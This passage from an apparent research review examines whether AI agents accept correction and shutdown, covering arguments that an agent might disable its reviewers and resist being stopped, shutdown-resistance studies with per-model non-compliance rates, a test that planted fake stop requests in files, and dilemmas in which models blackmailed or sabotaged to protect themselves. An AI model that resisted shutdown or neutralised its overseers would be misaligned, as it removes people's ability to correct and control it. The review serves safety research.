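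Clark argues that good intentions do not necessarily remove this incentive. An agent that aims at human welfare cannot benefit from harming humanity, but it might benefit from making a few reviewers ineffective. Suppose ten people can override an agent that serves a million. Destroying all ten people's welfare would reduce total welfare by only 0.001%. If removing their influence improved the agent's results by 1%, there would have to be at least 10,000 reviewers, or 1% of the population, before the harm to them outweighed the gain. This calculation assumes that a 1% improvement would raise total welfare by at most 1% of its present amount. Clark stipulates this scale rather than deriving it from evidence.

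Clark makes several concessions. With all its conditions attached, the central claim is "nearly analytic", meaning that it almost follows from the definitions. It does not establish how strong the incentive is, and it has no practical effect where the agent would lose more than it gained by influencing or removing reviewers. The conclusion reverses for an agent that is uncertain about its goal and has sufficiently rational reviewers, as in the off-switch game. It also fails if the agent treats people's autonomy as inviolable, or counts life under an unaccountable power as a harm to everyone. It is an open question whether real systems are settled in Clark's sense.

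Intervention records could make an agent less willing to be overruled. In the numerical example, a perfect reviewer adds 3.2 to the value of an action, while a careless one adds only 0.26. An agent that learns from experience that its reviewers are careless is still uncertain, but it has little reason left to welcome correction.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that arguments of this kind establish much about catastrophic risk. An agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and these may outweigh any benefit from staying switched on. To predict whether it would resist shutdown, we would have to know its goals and how it weighs them. Thorstad also argues that proposed technical solutions make agents perform considerably worse, so developers need better evidence of the danger before accepting that loss. Hudson's method would avoid much of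 the loss if its assumptions held.

Clark's argument allows this reply, since an agent that values people's informed control has a reason not to undermine it. But such an agent may be hard to recognise. Clark distinguishes *trust*, where people intervene less because they have seen accurately how an agent behaves, from *capture*, where they intervene less because the agent has distorted their information or limited their choices. Both produce the same intervention record. When Anthropic's own staff intervened less, the agent's higher success rate made trust a plausible explanation, but the number of interventions alone could not have ruled out capture.

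## Whether trained deference holds outside its training cases

An agent that stops whenever its reviewers tell it to may have learned that people are entitled to stop it, or only that agents usually stop in a certain kind of coding session. The difference shows only in situations unlike those in training, which is also where correction matters most, because nobody has checked how the agent behaves there.

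### Two predictions

Christiano (2017), in an essay also called *Corrigibility*, makes the optimistic case. Paul Christiano is one of the researchers who developed training on human feedback. He imagines an agent that tries to do what its reviewer would want at that moment. Reviewers want to be able to switch it off, so it switches off because they prefer it, and it doesn't need the uncertainty that drives the off-switch game. The argument has three premises:

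- An agent needs to know very little about people to predict that they don't want it to lie to them or ignore the off button. Recognising that a plan would mislead someone is also easier than devising the plan.
- These predictions get better as the agent becomes more capable.
- An agent with an imperfect picture of what people want can still tell that they would like the picture corrected. It will therefore help them correct it, and build successors that are easier to correct.

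Suppose a coding agent wrongly believes that its user cares more about speed than privacy. If it is corrigible in this sense, it will still tell the user which cloud service it chose, because the user would want to know. When the user objects, the agent's error shrinks. Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction" because developers only have to get the agent close enough that its remaining faults get corrected.

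The argument does not cover an agent that accepts correction only as a means to a goal it shares with people. Christiano points out that a slight difference between its goal and theirs could then make them adversaries. He also concedes that the argument mostly applies to situations like those in training, and that learned corrigibility can fail in unfamiliar ones.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect trained deference to fail outside its training cases. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints their argument from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent keeps running and keeps that goal. Training for hard tasks also rewards finding ways around obstacles, and an order to stop is one such obstacle. Training an agent to accept correction therefore works against most of its other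 training. The likely result, they say, is a "brittle" substitute for corrigibility that looks right in training but goes wrong as the agent gets smarter.

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, compares trained deference to teaching a system arithmetic and then training it to answer, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. The system may give that answer on problems like those in training, but the exception will probably fail on new problems because it conflicts with everything else the system has learned about addition.

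The disagreement is about whether accepting correction can be part of an agent's goals or will always be an exception to them. Greater capability should strengthen deference if it is part of the agent's goals and weaken it if it is an exception. Both sides can expect an agent to stop reliably in familiar sessions, so a high score in those sessions doesn't support one view over the other.

Christiano's view would gain support if an agent trained on a few kinds of correction also accepted other kinds, and if more capable models did so more reliably. It would gain even more if a partly corrigible agent, given a choice of further training data, picked data that made it easier to correct. Yudkowsky and Soares's view would gain support if agents failed to defer in unfamiliar sessions, especially where stopping meant abandoning the most progress, and if these failures got worse as models became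 more capable.

Their prediction is hard to refute with present models, because Yudkowsky expects some reasoning against correction to appear only at high levels of intelligence. A reader replying to *Why corrigibility is hard and important* cited an older article on the website Arbital that set a much lower threshold. According to the article, an AI would want to prevent its shutdown once it understood that it runs on a computer and that shutdown would end its actions. The reader thought Claude Sonnet 4.5 met this description, and asked whether anyone really expected it to hack into Anthropic to avoid its own retirement. This is a fair objection to the low threshold, but not to the claim about much more capable systems.

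### What shutdown tests have found

*Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) gave thirteen leading models a list of mathematics problems to work through. A model counted as resisting if it answered more problems despite a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

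Thorstad accepts this as some evidence that leading systems can resist shutdown, but notes that resistance in this task did no significant harm. The results for most of the other models could be evidence against widespread resistance. Thorstad also doubts that the experiment is strong evidence about cases where both the request to stop and the reasons for it are clear.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, made the request clearer. They take a recording of an agent at work, cut it off partway through, insert a request to shut down, and record what the model does next. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature that shows whether the request comes from the person in charge. Carrying on with the task, postponing and refusing all count as non-compliance.

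They tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software projects), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (developer sessions). With six wordings of the request and ten points of interruption, this came to 63,000 trials. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

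Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks without the signature check, so the model could not verify who had sent the request. In another 32 runs per model, they hid a request to stop inside a file or query result that the agent read during its work, and the right response was to carry on.

| Model | Non-compliant, SWE-chat | Non-compliant, Terminal-Bench | Same, without signature check | Stopped for a planted request |
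|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.1% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.8% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Gemini looks almost perfectly deferential on genuine requests, but the last column shows that it also stopped for most of the planted ones, as one would expect if it had a habit of stopping whenever it saw words telling it to stop. Fable 5 ignored almost all the planted requests and nearly a quarter of the genuine ones it could not verify, but it complied with essentially all the genuine ones it could check. Its behaviour followed the authority behind the request much more closely than Gemini's did. Qwen never obeyed a planted request, but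 it often disregarded genuine ones even when it could have checked them.

The models responded differently to genuine stop requests and to those planted in data. All the planted requests used one wording, an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer. The seven models disregarded that wording only 3.1% of the time when it arrived as a genuine request on Terminal-Bench without a signature check, but they stopped in only 64 of 224 runs (29%) when it was planted.

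Other results suggest that models have learned to respond to particular requests rather than to stop in general. On SWE-chat, Qwen disregarded 18.2% of plain requests to stop, three times its overall rate. Across all models, non-compliance was 2.7% for plain requests but 0.3% when the message said that the requesting team had cancelled the task. An agent that understood that an authorised person may stop it should treat the two alike. DeepSeek's non-compliance on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% near the start of a recording to 6.1% near the end, which fits the prediction that agents resist more when they have more progress to lose. But Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mostly because it stopped describing the requests as suspicious.

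Doubt about who sent the request cannot explain every failure. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the signature check had confirmed the request. Biyani and colleagues classified non-compliant responses by the model's stated reason. In 18.5% of them, the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing, so these failures are less serious than they look. In another 25.8%, it put the task first.

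The two studies suggest opposite relationships between capability and resistance. Schlatter and colleagues found the most resistance in the most capable models. In ShutdownMod, three open-weight models had the highest resistance rates, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol almost always complied. The tests differ too much for this to show a reversal. ShutdownMod measures only how a model responds to a request it has received, so, as Biyani and colleagues note, an agent that manipulated its reviewer into never sending one would get a perfect score.

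Neither study describes the models' training data. If GPT-5.6 Sol was trained on thousands of shutdown requests, its 0.3% result shows that the training worked on similar cases, but is only weak evidence that the model would defer in different ones.

### Training on cases and training on reasons

Anthropic has measured transfer directly in experiments where it controlled the training data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used three fictional dilemmas in which an agent could protect itself or its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option an average of 22% of the time across the three dilemmas.

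The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas, which reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values before choosing. Training on these lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set lowered it to about 1%.

In a third set of examples, a person, rather than the AI, faced an ethical problem, such as whether to get around some form of oversight to reach a reasonable goal. The person asked for advice, and the AI gave a thoughtful answer. Training on this set matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set of AI dilemmas. It also improved results on a broader automated assessment of the model's conduct more than training on the dilemmas did.

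Before training, a model rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%, so advice alone was not enough. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of better answers, but it shows that training on correct choices alone has a weak effect.

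An intervention record resembles the weakest of these training sets because it consists of cases, usually with a decision and no explanation. The analogy is imperfect, since Kutasov and colleagues trained on good conduct, not on people's corrections. Intervention records have a further disadvantage because many of the decisions in them are wrong.

When a user refuses to let an agent delete a folder of old reports, the agent could learn at least three lessons: never delete anything, never delete anything without a copy, or let users decide what happens to their own files. Whichever it learned, it would behave the same way with the next folder. Its behavior would differ depending on the lesson if the user ordered a deletion, or if the agent was about to overwrite a database.

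A model's earlier training can influence how it generalises from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values they were meant to have, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on the documents. A model might therefore learn more from an intervention log if its developer first trained it on documents explaining why people need to be able to overrule it.

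The developer could also add reasons to the log, most simply by asking reviewers why they refused an action. Having a model write the explanations afterwards would be cheaper but riskier. The reviewer in the earlier example who distrusts Perl refuses actions without explaining why, and a model could write a plausible safety argument for each refusal. The agent would then learn the reviewer's prejudice as a safety principle, and might apply it more widely than the reviewer did.

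The variety of the training data also matters. When Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools that were never needed to ordinary chat exchanges about harmful requests, the model's behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster during training. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved considerably better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. A company that trains an agent on logs from one coding tool and then sells it under a new name in another product should not assume that the agent's deference will carry over.

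Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who compared training methods on a limited set of tests, mostly with older models. Training on reasons can transfer better than training on cases alone and still not transfer far enough. Both findings are reasons to assume that what an agent learns from intervention logs will be narrow until a test shows otherwise. The cost rule that Qwen3.5-9B learned did carry over to film ratings, but its training examples spelled out the calculation.

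### When a model suspects a test

A test of deference in new situations can still mislead if the model recognises it as a test. Being tested is already familiar to the model, and its good behaviour may depend on believing that someone is checking.

Biyani and colleagues had two other language models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation, to see how obvious their tests were. The benchmark recordings scored 0.92 and 0.97 even before the shutdown request. The SWE-chat sessions scored 0.43 before the request and 0.79 after it, so the request itself made them look much more like tests. But genuine transcripts from ordinary use scored 0.81 with the same judges, so 0.79 is not unusually high. Because the scores came from outside judges, they do not show what the tested models believed.

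Reading a model's written reasoning may not settle the question either. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a suspicion could affect its behaviour without appearing in the transcript.

Christiano has become more worried about this kind of failure. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he writes that developers have "only very crude tools" for controlling how models generalise. Penalising bad behaviour in training could produce a model that still pursues reward but tries harder to avoid the penalty, and he thinks recent evidence has made this look more likely. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman.

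This casts doubt on whether training will produce a partly corrigible agent, especially with methods such as RLIF, which use interventions as penalties. It doesn't refute his 2017 argument, which concerns what happens to an agent that is already partly corrigible.

### Separating habit from deference

To find out what an agent has learned from an intervention log, a developer needs to test it in cases where habit and deference lead to different actions. This means keeping three things out of the training data.

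The developer should hold out some reviewers from training, preferably ones whose habits differ from those of the training reviewers. If the agent works with the new reviewers but still asks when the old ones would have stepped in, it has learned the old reviewers' habits. The developer should also hold out whole kinds of action. For example, an agent could train on interventions in file and shell commands, then be tested on emails and payments.

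A test is most informative when the log predicts one thing and a legitimate instruction requires another. Suppose reviewers in the log nearly always stopped deletions and never stopped the agent from formatting code. In the test, an authorised user explicitly confirms a deletion after hearing the risks, or tells the agent to stop formatting. The table gives invented results for two agents.

| Situation | Agent A stops | Agent B stops |
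|---|---|---|
| Log predicts an override, user says stop | 98% | 99% |
| Log predicts no override, user says continue | 2% | 1% |
| Log predicts an override, user says continue | 85% | 6% |
| Log predicts no override, user says stop | 30% | 97% |

The agents are almost indistinguishable on the top two rows, which make up most of an ordinary log. The other two rows show that A follows the reviewers' habits and B follows the user. With the log's prediction held fixed, the user's instruction changes the rate of stopping by an average of about 20 percentage points for A and about 95 for B.

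The test also needs requests from people without authority, like the planted ones in ShutdownMod, because an agent that obeyed every instruction to stop would do well on the last row. It should also include some legitimate orders that the agent has good reason to think are mistaken. Otherwise, an agent that defers only to people who are probably right would pass.

To test whether the log caused the behaviour, the developer should compare the trained agent with the same model before training and with a copy trained on a log whose interventions have been moved to random steps. The developer could also train a copy on the same interventions with the reviewers' reasons attached. Repeating the comparison with models of different capability would bear on the dispute between Christiano and his critics. Natural continuations of real sessions are better material for these comparisons than benchmark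 tasks because they look less like tests.

A test of whether an agent follows instructions that conflict with its habits has to be fairly large. If the agent makes no mistakes in 300 independent conflicts, the developer can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 1%. Ten interruptions of the same session provide less evidence than ten separate sessions because they aren't independent.

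Several experiments cover parts of this test, but it is unclear whether anyone has run all of it. Guo and colleagues compared models trained on different groups of web users, but they measured how well each model predicted interventions, not whether it obeyed instructions that went against its prediction. The planted requests of Biyani and colleagues come closest to separating a habit of stopping from deference to a legitimate order, but they used finished commercial and open models, so their results cannot show what training on interventions contributed.

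Related proposals have also had little testing. Max Harms, who proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, says there are essentially no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing the idea in practice, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with him.
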